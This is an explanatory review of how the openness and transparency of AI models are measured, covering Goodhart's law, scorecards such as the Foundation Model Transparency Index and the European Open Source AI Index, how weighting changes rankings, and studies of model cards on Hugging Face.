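| Predictive | Does it predict related events? | High scorers shut down as soon as the developer ends its support |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the measure? | Funders drop the low scorers, who need help most |

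A measure that passes these checks in one place may fail them in another. For example, the number of adapted models on Hugging Face may be a good guide to activity where developers use that website, but not where they share files on memory sticks.

### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart noted that monetary statistics stopped being reliable guides once central banks adopted them as targets. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the familiar version of Goodhart's law to Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

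*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, all of which could affect measures of openness.

Regressional Goodhart happens even if everyone is honest. Suppose a model's openness score equals its true usefulness to outsiders plus random error. Anyone who picks the top scorers will tend to pick models with positive errors. If usefulness and error are independent, follow bell curves and have equal variance, the best estimate of a model's usefulness is halfway between its score and the average. When the average is 60, a model that scores 90 probably has a true usefulness of about 75.

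In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds in the normal range no longer holds at the extremes. Ten pages of documentation usually help more than one, but a developer rewarded for length may publish a thousand pages that nobody can search.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing what it is meant to measure. For example, careful teams may test their models thoroughly and also write model cards, so cards are correlated with good testing. Requiring careless teams to write cards too will not improve their testing, and it will make cards a less reliable sign of good testing.

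The adversarial kind involves someone with different aims who exploits the measure. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse feared this in early 2024, when a draft of the EU's AI Act excused models under open licences from some documentation duties. A company could have gained the exemption by putting an open licence on its model's weights alone, a form of open-washing. They called the licence a "single pressure point" for corporate lobbying and drew a parallel with fair trade coffee. Fair trade began as a grassroots effort to get farmers better terms, but its standards weakened after multinationals such as Starbucks and Nestlé joined.

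Liesenfeld and Dingemanse propose scoring many components of a release separately, each on a graded scale. This makes cheating harder, because a developer has to produce more than a licence. The incentive to cheat remains, though, since a developer can collect points on the components that are easy to release and withhold the training data.

*Evaluation of software impact designed for biomedical research* (2023) suggests that Goodhart's law can be useful for yes-or-no practices such as depositing code in a public archive, because pursuing the target means doing the right thing. Counts such as downloads or citations would easily become meaningless if people pursued them as targets. Yes-or-no targets also need a minimum standard, because without one an empty model card would meet the target.

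Even a sound measure needs repeated checks. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) explains that researchers validate a score on the systems that exist at the time. If developers then build new systems mainly to raise that score, the earlier validation may not apply to them.

### Failures of openness as losses

Paris and Rismani take their approach to openness from system safety, a branch of engineering that tries to prevent losses such as deaths, injuries and damage to property. Its central idea is that safety depends on how the parts of a system work together. For example, a self-driving car can crash even when its brakes and software each work as designed, if the software was written for a shorter braking distance than the brakes can achieve. Engineers therefore study the interactions between parts, the limits that keep the system safe, and the feedback that warns people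 when something is going wrong.

Paris and Rismani suggest treating a failure of openness as a loss in this sense. They adapt five lessons from system safety to help detect such failures before release.

The most basic lesson is to assess openness in the context where a system will be used. For the dialect model, this means asking what the speakers know about AI and what they can afford, because a model that a well-funded university can easily adapt may be useless to a village school.

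Assessors should also look for social and technical constraints, because a simple chain of causes seldom explains a failure. The speakers may lack money and skills, and may also live under rules that restrict their digital infrastructure. If all tutorials and online discussions are in other languages, or if discrimination keeps the speakers out of the AI community, money alone will not solve the problem.

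Another lesson is that people can have different mental models, or ideas of how something works. Accidents can happen because an operator and an engineer understand a machine differently, and the dialect speakers may likewise not know what "open source" allows. Developers can also misunderstand users. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run AI models on their own machines. Its members know that many "open" models lack training data or code, but they care more about whether a model is useful and under their control. A developer who assumed that such users wanted every component could spend a lot of effort on files that few of them would use.

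Developers should plan for openness from the start, because other organisations may control some of what they want to release. For example, a third party might own the dialect model's training data. That party could refuse to publish later versions, and the speakers might have no way to get their recordings removed.

Finally, openness changes over time, just as a safe system can gradually become dangerous. An assessment on release day should therefore cover maintenance plans.

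The comparison with safety has limits. A plane crash is hard to miss, but a failure of openness is usually something that does not happen, and nobody files a report when a school decides not to adapt a model. The school may not have wanted to adapt it, in which case nothing has failed. An aircraft manufacturer is also responsible for the whole aircraft, whereas no single body is in charge of a model, the price of computers and the local school budget. Paris and Rismani offer no data, so we do not yet know whether assessors who use their lessons predict failures better than those who use a checklist.

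### The dialect model in numbers

The numbers below, all invented, show how much the choice of indicator matters in this case. Suppose 400 people in the dialect's region develop software, and the organisation set its targets before the release.

| Link in the chain | Indicator | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release properties | Weights, code, data, documentation and free licence published | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
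| Knowing | Local developers who know that they may download and change the model | 50% | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Running | Those who know of it and have a machine that can run it | 50% | 60 of 120 (50%) |
| Adapting | Those who can run it and have made their own version | 20% | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Maintaining | Those who adapted it and still maintain their version a year later without the organisation's help | 60% | 3 of 15 (20%) |

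If every link had exactly met its target, 12 developers would still be maintaining a version after a year (400 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6), but only three are. Knowing and maintaining fell short of their targets, while running and adapting met or exceeded theirs.

The organisation can use the same arithmetic to decide what to do next. If a publicity campaign had raised awareness to 50% and nothing else had changed, five developers would still be maintaining a version. If a maintenance fund had instead kept 60% of the versions going, the number would be nine. Both together would have produced 15, more than the target. This assumes the developers who hear of the model through a campaign are as keen as those who found it on their own, which is probably too optimistic.

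Other indicators would have made the release look much more successful. An evaluator with a checklist would have given it full marks on release day and again a year later. A download counter might have shown 9,000 downloads, most of them by researchers in other countries. A count of adapted versions on a public website would have found 15 after six months and probably 15 again after a year, because few people delete projects they have abandoned. An evaluator would have had to contact the developers to learn that 12 had given up.

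The table shows where people drop out, but not why. To learn why, someone would have to ask the 12 developers whether they ran out of money, lost interest or found a better model. The warning against simple causal chains applies here, because the same export rule could stop one developer from running the model and another from maintaining it, so two weak links may have a single cause.

Comparison with a similar community could reduce the result further. Suppose the three surviving versions brought the number of locally run services in the dialect from two to five, while in a similar community where nobody released a model, the number rose from three to four over the same year, perhaps because general-purpose models had improved. The difference-in-differences estimate is (5 − 2) − (4 − 3) = 2 extra services. With only one community on each side, even this difference could be due to chance.

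### What existing measures cover

Evaluators can take some indicators from existing research. For *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) searched the computing literature for ways to measure whether an AI system follows ethical principles. They used a list of 11 principles from an earlier survey of AI ethics guidelines and extracted 791 measures from 257 peer-reviewed papers. The 11 principles include several of the intended effects of openness, though not openness itself.

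The team sorted the measures with another scheme from system safety. An attribute is something observable about a system or one of its parts, such as how it distributes loan approvals. A criterion sets the acceptable range for an attribute. If the attribute falls outside that range, the system is in a hazardous state, which may lead to harm, such as someone being unfairly refused a loan.

About 90% of the measures concern four principles: fairness (367 measures), transparency (167), privacy (112) and trust (84). The other seven principles share 79 measures. Two of those seven, responsibility and "freedom and autonomy", are close to the accountability and independence that advocates expect from openness. The transparency measures mostly assess whether users understand a model's predictions, or how faithfully an automatic explanation reflects the model's behaviour, rather than whether outsiders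 can find out how a company built the model. This makes them less useful here than their number suggests.

Most measures assess a single part of a system. About 57% assess the model and 43% its output, with some overlap, while a quarter assess how users interact with the output. Rismani and colleagues found no case of researchers tracing a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. For example, the HONEST score is the proportion of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. It measures a hazard, but not whether anyone read those sentences or how they were affected.

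Only 213 measures, or 27%, had a stated criterion, and few papers discussed what the threshold should be. Practitioners often rely on rules of thumb, such as requiring a disadvantaged group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. Some criteria are too vague to apply, such as the advice that good explanations should be "sparse". Measurement over time was even rarer. Apart from a few studies that tracked energy use or carbon emissions, the papers did not explain how to use their measures for long-term monitoring.

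About 17% of the measures rely on self-reports, such as whether people feel they understand a system. The researchers found it hard to tell what hazard or harm these answers indicate, because people's impressions can differ from the facts. For example, a dialect speaker may feel in control of a service that depends entirely on a foreign company.

The review team collected papers only until February 2024 and searched mainly computing publications, so it could easily have missed work by economists and political scientists, who are more used to measuring effects on society. The team also relied heavily on judgement to sort measures by hazard and harm. Still, anyone who wants to measure independence or accountability will find few ready-made tools in this literature and will have to build most of the chain themselves.

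### Effects beyond the developer's control

Developers can reasonably object that many effects depend on things outside their control, such as chip prices and export controls. It would be unfair to rate the dialect organisation poorly because a trade dispute doubled the price of processors. Effects also take time and money to observe, while anyone can check a licence in a minute.

Measuring each link separately addresses much of the complaint about fairness. If higher prices cut the number of developers who can run the model from 60 to 30, the organisation still gets five out of five for its release, and the loss appears in the table at the running stage. The organisation could then release a smaller version of the model, and a government could pay for shared computers. A single overall score would hide the reason for the decline and might lead funders to punish the wrong party.

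Following people through the stages also takes less work than it seems, because there are fewer of them to follow at each stage. In the dialect example, a random sample of 100 of the 400 developers would give the share who know about the model to within about eight percentage points, which is enough to tell 30% from the target of 50%. Finding out who still maintains a version takes 15 phone calls. For a model with millions of users around the world, nobody could list everyone to follow, so evaluators would have to choose a few groups to study.

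With separate measurement, each party can meet its own target while the community gains nothing, so somebody still has to check the final effect and compare it with what would have happened anyway. Evaluators will also miss whatever they did not think to include, so Bogen recommends broad, exploratory studies alongside narrow tests. For example, a foreign company might use the dialect model to build a popular keyboard app. The speakers would gain a useful tool and a new dependency, but a table that tracks only local developers would include neither.

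## Scorecards and indexes of openness and transparency

Most published evaluations of openness measure release properties, the first link in the chain. An assessor reads a developer's website, papers and licence, scores what is there, and adds up the marks. This takes little effort and other people can repeat it, so there are now many scorecards. They differ in what they count and how they combine the marks, so the same developer can rank at the top of one and the bottom of another.

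### Pass or fail, classes and grades

An AI system either meets the Open Source AI Definition or fails it. As Kalra explains in *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains* (2025), a developer must release the weights, the code for training and running the model, and detailed information about the training data, all on terms that the Open Source Initiative approves. A lab that publishes its weights and code but describes its data only vaguely gets the same result as a lab that publishes nothing. The definition is meant to secure the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system, but an assessor only has to check the properties of the release, not whether any outsider has studied or modified the system.

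A pass-or-fail verdict like this helps a funder decide whether a project qualifies for a grant. It is less useful for comparing models, because almost all of those on the market fail, including all sixteen releases that Mozilla checked in 2026.

The Model Openness Framework, which White and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead sorts releases into three classes, which are also based on properties of the release. Class III, "Open Model", covers the weights, the architecture and basic documentation. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, testing and running the model, and Class I, "Open Science", adds the training data and a fuller research record. Each class includes everything in the class below, so a release with all the data but no training code stays in Class III. According to Kalra, the framework also separates completeness (which components the developer has released) from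 openness (the licences on them). A model released with every component, but under a licence that forbids commercial use, is complete but not open.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse grade each component of an AI system separately, and their method is the basis of the European Open Source AI Index. For a text generator, they use 14 dimensions. Five cover the availability of the source code and of the data and weights for both the base model and the version tuned to follow instructions. Six cover documentation, including a model card, a peer-reviewed paper and a data sheet describing the training data. The last three are the licence, an API and an installable software package. An assessor marks each dimension as open (1 point), partial (0.5) or closed (0). The index's database links to the evidence for every mark, so a developer who disagrees can point to the exact document.

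Liesenfeld and Dingemanse demonstrate the method on BloomZ, from the international research collaboration BigScience, and Llama 2, from Meta. Both makers called their models open source. BigScience published the code for training, fine-tuning and running its model, while Meta published only scripts for running Llama 2. BigScience documented its training data in detail, and Meta described its own as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". Both released the weights, although Meta made people fill in a form first. BigScience researchers had also written several peer-reviewed papers, including one that estimated the carbon emissions from training. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found no peer-reviewed paper about Llama 2.

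In a survey of 40 text generators, BloomZ and the research institute AllenAI's OLMo Instruct ranked near the top for openness. The developers of roughly the bottom third released little besides weights, and some of these models were barely more open than ChatGPT, which the researchers included as a closed reference point. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral were all in the lower ranks.

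BloomZ also shows how much a model's result depends on the type of instrument. Its weights are released under a Responsible AI License, whose restrictions on use would be enough to make it fail the Open Source AI Definition, but on the European scale a restrictive licence lowers a model's score by at most one point out of fourteen.

Even the graded scales give credit for quite different things. The *Openness Index Methodology* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, includes a scale of 0 to 3 for access to the weights. A closed model with an ordinary API gets 2 on this scale, whereas the European scale gives closed weights nothing and counts an API separately. Artificial Analysis (2025) said when it launched the index that the score measures the degree of openness without presuming that any particular score is best.

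The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates companies, scoring each through its flagship foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which people build other products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model ("upstream"), such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards ("downstream"), such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

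| Instrument | What it rates | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI Definition | One release | Pass or fail | Properties, chosen to permit four actions |
| Model Openness Framework | One release | One of three classes | Properties |
| European Open Source AI Index | One release | Sum of graded marks | Properties |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | One company | 0 to 100 | Mostly properties (what the company discloses), with a few actions |

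The actions scored in the Foundation Model Transparency Index include giving a third party direct access to the training data. None of the four instruments measures intended effects. One of the index's indicators concerns a model's benefits, but a company earns the point by publishing an assessment of them, whatever the assessment found.

### Claims of openness that releases do not meet

Scorecards are well suited to exposing open-washing because an assessor can compare a company's claims of openness with what it has released. The European Open Source AI Index's *News overview* traces open-washing to 2018, when Google marketed its language model BERT as open source. In August 2025, the index described Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton, as the "least open 'open' AI assistant" and a new record in open-washing.

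Liesenfeld and Dingemanse describe a practice they call "release by blogpost". A company announces a model in a post that praises its openness and includes a table of benchmark results, but publishes no paper for other scientists to review. The company borrows the prestige of science and open source without doing the work that either involves. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also say that the press repeated Meta's description of Llama 2 and Llama 3 as open source almost without exception, though they quote only two headlines.

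They expect harm if a large company gets a reputation for openness without being very open. Funders may see less reason to pay for projects that are really open, and scientists who choose a model because of its label may find they cannot examine it. This is plausible, but they have no figures on funding or on abandoned research. It would be useful to know, for example, whether grants to fully open projects fell after Llama 2 came out.

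How common open-washing appears also depends on which component is assessed. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse note that almost half of the text generators would seem open if open weights were enough, but only a handful would if the test were openness about instruction tuning. An assessor therefore has to establish what a company claimed as well as what it released. A company that publishes weights and calls them "open weights" hasn't misled anyone, even if its model scores low. The G7's four labels should make it easier to compare claims with releases, provided companies use them.

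### The 2025 transparency index

The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, scored ten developers, with an average of 37. The second, in May 2024, scored fourteen, with an average of 58. The third, in December 2025, scored thirteen, with an average of 40.69. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026.

Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven agreed. One of the others said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined and have no score. The researchers considered six other companies too important to leave out, so they compiled reports on them from public documents.

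For those six companies, the team also had an AI agent search the same sources. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant material that the team had overlooked, and for eight it missed material that the team had found. Experts still had to check what it found, because some of it only looked relevant. This suggests that even a careful human search misses a good deal of what companies publish.

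Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, 1,300 decisions in all. They agreed on 89.4%, the highest rate of any edition, and settled the other 138 by discussion. That is good agreement, but the average score before companies responded to their scores was about 31 points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would still agree 57% of the time. The disagreements also average almost eleven per company, more than the gap between most neighbours in the middle of the ranking.

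The researchers then sent every company its provisional scores. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19 points. Some changes added new information and others corrected mistakes, so the final scores partly reflect how much work a company put into its reply. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that effort considerably influences the scores.

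| Company | Flagship model's weights | First report compiled by | Score in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | Company | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Closed | Company | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | Company | 66 | Fell by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | Closed | Researchers | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Closed | Company | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | Closed | Company | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | Closed | Company | 35 | −14 |
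| DeepSeek | Open | Researchers | 32 | New |
| Meta | Open | Company | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | Open | Researchers | 26 | New |
| Mistral | Closed | Researchers | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | Closed | Researchers | 14 | New |
| xAI | Closed | Researchers | 14 | New |

Companies disclosed least about their training data. They earned an average of 15% of the points on indicators about the data's properties, such as its size and languages, and eight of the thirteen companies earned none. They also did poorly on usage data (25%), computing power (26%) and the model's impact (29%). Ten companies published none of the key facts about the environmental cost of training. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorized answers.

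Companies scored much higher on terms of use, lists of forbidden uses and advice for customers. Such documents help a company in court and make its product easier to sell, while details of the training data could help a copyright holder sue. These incentives don't fully explain the scores, since IBM got all 34 upstream points, including those for disclosing the cost of its model (about $10 million), while Mistral and Midjourney got none. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends mostly on how much a company prioritizes it.

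However, IBM's example may be hard to generalise. Its $10 million model is small, and Wan and colleagues note that companies are most secretive about the models that probably took the most computing power to train. A developer that has spent a hundred times as much on a model has more to lose by explaining how it built it.

### Do companies that open their weights disclose more?

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) warns against assuming that a company with open weights is also transparent about its practices. In 2025, the five companies with open-weight flagships averaged 50 points, against 35 for the eight with closed ones. But within the open group, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much better known, averaged 30. Without IBM, the open group's average drops to 39. Even with IBM included, its median is lower than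 the closed group's, at 32 against 37.

The high scores may reflect who the companies' customers are rather than whether the companies release weights. The top three, IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, all sell mainly to other businesses, and Writer's flagship model is closed. A bank that builds a service on another company's model takes on some of the legal risk and will ask where the data came from, while few users of a free chatbot will. Thirteen companies are too few to separate the influence of customers from that of openness. Following companies that change their release policy would help. Mistral, for instance, was scored on an open model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points, but the researchers had also changed the indicators and had to compile Mistral's 2025 report themselves.

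### Why the fall from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret

The drop in the average may not be strong evidence that AI companies have become more secretive, because three things besides their behaviour changed between the editions. Stanford HAI reported the drop under a headline that transparency is on the decline, though the article mentions that the criteria changed.

Around two thirds of the seventeen-point drop in the index's average score from 2024 to 2025 comes from a change in which companies it covers. Five companies from 2024 dropped out, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered in 2025 with an average of 21.5. The nine companies in both editions fell by an average of about six points. Among them, IBM and Writer gained 47 points between them, and the other seven lost roughly 100 in total.

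Wan and colleagues also changed the indicators, keeping only nine of the hundred the same, deriving 36 from older ones by rewording, merging or splitting them, and writing 55 new ones. Many became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point by saying its language model was capable of "text generation"; in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained the model to have. A company that published the same documents in both years could therefore lose points. A few rules became more lenient. Companies now need to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, and can earn a point by stating that they lack a piece of information and naming the firm that has it.

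Finally, the researchers gathered the information differently in 2025, when only seven of thirteen companies wrote their own reports, compared with all fourteen in 2024. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to take part fell from 74% to 30%. A company that writes its own report can include facts it has never published, which an outside researcher cannot do. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25.

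Part of that gap exists because secretive companies are less likely to take part. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators based on things anyone can see, such as whether the weights are public. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of six, while the others averaged 3.5. This difference is in the same direction as the overall gap but proportionally much smaller, which suggests that the method of gathering information also has a large influence on scores.

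The same caution applies to the rise in the average score from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. The researchers collected all the information themselves in 2023, but in 2024 companies wrote their own reports and made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. This disclosure was real, but the change of method prompted much of it, so the higher average does not show that the industry had become more open on its own.

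Some companies certainly did disclose less in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the energy used in training, even though it ranked third overall. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and disclosed the type of processor it used but not the number. Change across the industry is harder to measure, because the best available comparison would use only the nine companies and nine indicators common to both years. That gives 81 answers per year on a narrow range of subjects.

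### EleutherAI's critique

*How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), the most detailed criticism of the index, appeared shortly after the first edition. Nathan Lambert and three co-authors wrote it for EleutherAI. They disclosed that they had worked on BloomZ or belonged to institutions that had, and that they thought the index had treated the model unfairly. Their own rescoring gave BloomZ 85 points, in a year when no developer officially got more than 54.

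Critics mainly object that transparency is a means to other goals, such as accountability, but the index adds up disclosures without assessing whether each one serves any such goal. A high score might therefore reflect many documents that help nobody.

They also argue that the index rates how well a company documents a commercial product, and they count more than ten questions that make no sense for a model that researchers give away. For example, developers earned points for disclosing how many people their model affects. The makers of BloomZ could not know this without secretly monitoring everyone who had downloaded it, which would violate users' trust. BloomZ also lost points for lacking a policy on permitted uses, although its licence contains one. OpenAI got half the points on "Methods" and "Model Basics" for GPT-4, despite revealing nothing substantial about how it made the model.

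Another complaint is that the index awarded too few points for openness. Full access to model weights earned one point and access to the data two, so what researchers regard as the core of openness was worth 3 points out of 100. The index team replied that releasing weights earned points on six indicators, but EleutherAI found that GPT-4, a closed model, had received five of the six. EleutherAI has the better argument, because releasing the weights therefore added only one point.

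EleutherAI's last major worry is that companies could game the index, a case of Goodhart's law. The index had pointed out that a company could score 82 by copying the best existing practice on each indicator. EleutherAI saw this as a way to look transparent. Unlike a small research group, a rich company could hire staff to write something on every indicator.

#### What has changed since

The 2025 edition meets several of these objections. Wan and colleagues now score only companies, so research projects no longer lose points for not behaving like businesses. They made vague indicators stricter. For example, a company that claims outsiders can reproduce its tests must publish the code and prompts. They also merged overlapping questions about risks, limitations and trustworthiness. Developers who rent computing power can avoid losing points when their supplier keeps its energy use secret. EleutherAI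 had complained that nobody reported how much scores changed when companies objected to them, and the new edition reports this change as 9.71 points. Lambert was one of the outside experts who reviewed the new indicators.

The evidence on gaming is mixed. In the final scores, the six established technology firms average 41 and the seven start-ups 40, so big companies do not show the expected advantage. However, Wan and colleagues supplied a model answer for each indicator and report that almost all of IBM's disclosures follow the format of these examples. This could reflect useful standardisation or writing to score well. IBM's disclosures include its training costs and energy use, which are hard to dismiss as padding, but someone would have to check them to be sure.

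Open weights still earn one point out of 100. Outside access to the data, a description good enough to rebuild the dataset, and working code for training and running the model earn one each. Leaving out non-commercial developers is fair to them, but it also excludes the most open models. A reader would not learn that a university or a public consortium had published everything that Meta and OpenAI withhold, and might think no developer could disclose more than IBM.

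EleutherAI's objection about purpose also remains. Wan and colleagues agree with it in principle, since they call transparency "an instrumental good for multiple societal goals". But their index does not match indicators to goals, and a point for a whistleblower policy counts the same toward the total as a point for disclosing the amount of water used in training. The index also does not measure whether anyone has read the disclosures. Answering EleutherAI fully would require following some of them to a regulator, customer or journalist and finding out what happened next.

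### How weights decide a ranking

Other scorecards rank the same companies very differently. *Silent Updates* (2026) rated nine companies on how well they disclose changes to models that people are already using. OpenAI came first with 23 points and Meta last with 8, and the average was 16.4, or 44% of the maximum. Yet *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, ranked two of Meta's small Llama models third among 39 models, tied with OpenAI's open-weight models. Its 21 questions are based on the documentation requirements of the EU's AI Act. The Swiss model Apertus 70B, which its developers designed with that law in mind, came first with 38 points out of 42.

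These results are compatible because they concern different models and questions. A company can document a small model well at release and say little about later changes to its other products. *Silent Updates* also found that companies hosting other developers' models often do not disclose whether they have compressed them, so users of an open model may not know which version they are using.

Rankings can change even when everyone agrees on the facts. Alder and Birch are two invented developers. Alder is a university group that publishes everything needed to rebuild its model but has no lawyers or support staff. Birch is a company that publishes its model's weights and good customer documentation but keeps its training methods secret. An assessor marks six components on the European scale of 0, 0.5 and 1.

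| Component | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 |
| Training code | 1 | 0 |
| Training data | 1 | 0 |
| Model card | 0.5 | 1 |
| Policy on permitted uses | 0 | 1 |
| Process for reporting faults | 0 | 1 |
| **Score if all components count equally** | 3.5 of 6 (58%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| **Score if code and data count double** | 5.5 of 8 (69%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |

Birch scores higher if all components count equally, and Alder scores higher if training code and training data count double. A smaller increase in weight is enough to change the order. If code and data each have weight *w* and everything else has weight 1, Alder scores 1.5 + 2*w* and Birch scores 4. They tie when *w* is 1.25, so Alder ranks higher for anyone who weights code and data more than 25% above the other components.

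Adding questions has the same effect as changing weights. Suppose the assessor splits the question about the policy on permitted uses into three, about who may use the model, for what, and how the company enforces its rules. Birch gets two more points and Alder none, although neither has changed its conduct. EleutherAI criticized the first transparency index for this, since it had several questions on some topics and one on others.

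The published results allow a similar calculation for real companies. Google scored two points more than Amazon in 2025, earning ten points that Amazon missed and missing eight that Amazon earned. If each of those eight counted just over a quarter more than the other points, Amazon would overtake Google. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is much more secure. Anthropic earned thirteen points that OpenAI missed, while OpenAI earned only two that Anthropic missed, for its reward scheme for people who find flaws and its policy on deleting user data. OpenAI's two points would each have to count more than six times as much as the others to reverse the order. If one developer does at least as well as another on every indicator and better on some, no choice of weights can put it behind. An index could report which of its rankings are secure, so that readers would know to ignore the difference between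 Google and Amazon.

No single way of weighting an index's criteria is correct for everyone. According to Kalra, scientists need the code, data and model weights to repeat an experiment, whereas musicians and artists care more about whose work the developer used and on what terms. Banks and hospitals need records that let an inspector reconstruct a decision, but these records can stay inside the organisation. Kalra thinks full scientific openness would serve all these groups best. That may be true of many models, but Kalra also warns that publishing everything about a security-critical system could help attackers.

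Equal weights are also a choice, though they look neutral. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse use them for simplicity and suggest giving training data more weight where its contents matter. They predict that companies will lobby to give the most weight to the components that are easiest to release, and describe their overview of scoring methods as "both a manual for lobbyists and the means to counter them". The European index publishes its individual marks, so a hospital or a musicians' union can apply its own weights and see whether the same models still rank highest.

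## Model documentation: field counts and experiments

Several of these scorecards award a mark for having a model card, whether or not the card has helped anyone. Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They hoped that people choosing between models would compare them on fairness as well as accuracy, that software developers would consider a model's performance when designing products, and that regulators would learn which questions to ask. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposes a similar document for training data. A datasheet records who collected a dataset, when and why, what it contains, and what users should watch out for. It is meant to make the dataset's creators reflect on their choices as they write it, and to help other people pick suitable data and avoid misusing it.

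An empty document can do none of this, so several teams have checked what developers write.

### What model cards contain

The largest early count is *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). It examined 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face on October 1, 2022, and found that 32,111 (43%) had a model card. The website then had under 3% of the models it has now. A program searched each card for keywords to see which of the usual sections it covered.

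| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even the 2% figure for environmental impact overstates how many developers thought about the subject, because automatic model-building tools appear to have generated 542 of the 639 cards with such a section.

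The share of cards with a limitations section was also falling, by about 0.3 percentage points a week. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a growing reluctance to discuss weaknesses. But the site was growing by 3% a week, so newcomers who posted cards without that section could have lowered the share even if established developers had not become more reluctant.

Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that cards promote the use of models, but it could equally mean that developers put more effort into documenting a model once many people use it.

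*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted 1,247,149 model cards, covering 67% of models by August 2025. Half the cards had fewer than about 240 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined machine-readable inventories of what goes into a model. Nearly all identified the model correctly enough to find it, but the fields that depend on the model card had the largest gaps.

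*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90 of 100 Hugging Face cards, but only about 20 covered interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why a model produces a given output. Evaluation coverage is unlikely to have risen from 15% to over 90% in three years. The *Atlas* used a small selection of cards for varied types and sizes of model, so the two figures probably differ because of which cards the researchers picked and what they counted as evaluation.

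A keyword search also counts an empty phrase the same as a useful paragraph. For *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) read 132 documents by hand and checked each against 22 yes-or-no questions based on the original proposal. For 18 of the questions, fewer than half of the documents had an answer. Of the documents, 32% mentioned uses for which the model was unsuitable, and 35% included any discussion of ethics. Under 10% explained how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem, and similarly few gave a measurement of one.

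The sample included 50 popular models from Hugging Face, which labels every model's description "Model Card" and offers lessons on writing one. It also included 30 GitHub projects that never mention model cards. On average the two groups provided similar information, and only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards discussed ethics or bias, so the label alone seems to have had little effect. Companies, and GitHub developers who chose to use the format, covered more of the questions, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

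The answers also varied greatly in quality. One card describes its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model", which leaves users to guess whether it can handle chat messages as well as news articles. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that finds people and bags in photographs, warns of trouble with objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and dark scenes. A company installing cameras in a car park could use these details.

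### Popular models have longer cards

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give more recent figures in *Learning From the Best*. They started with the 2.67 million models on Hugging Face in February 2026 and removed those that were less than six months old, were very small, or had fewer than two likes. That left 66,909 models. They then compared the top 10% by monthly downloads with the bottom 80%.

The median model card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the unpopular one, but the lengths overlap considerably. In a random pairing of one model from each group, the popular model would have the longer card about 65% of the time.

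Wu and colleagues also trained a program to tell popular models from unpopular ones using 26 features. Given one of each, it ranked the popular model higher 86% of the time. Card length contributed the most, but scrambling its data made the program only 3.5 percentage points worse. File size came second, at 2.7 points, and Wu and colleagues warn developers not to conclude that they should make their models larger. The same caution applies to longer cards, because a famous company has both staff to write documentation and a reputation that attracts users, and the analysis does not separate the two.

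*Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) similarly reports a correlation between documentation quality and reuse, but notes that performance and hardware requirements also influence which models people adopt.

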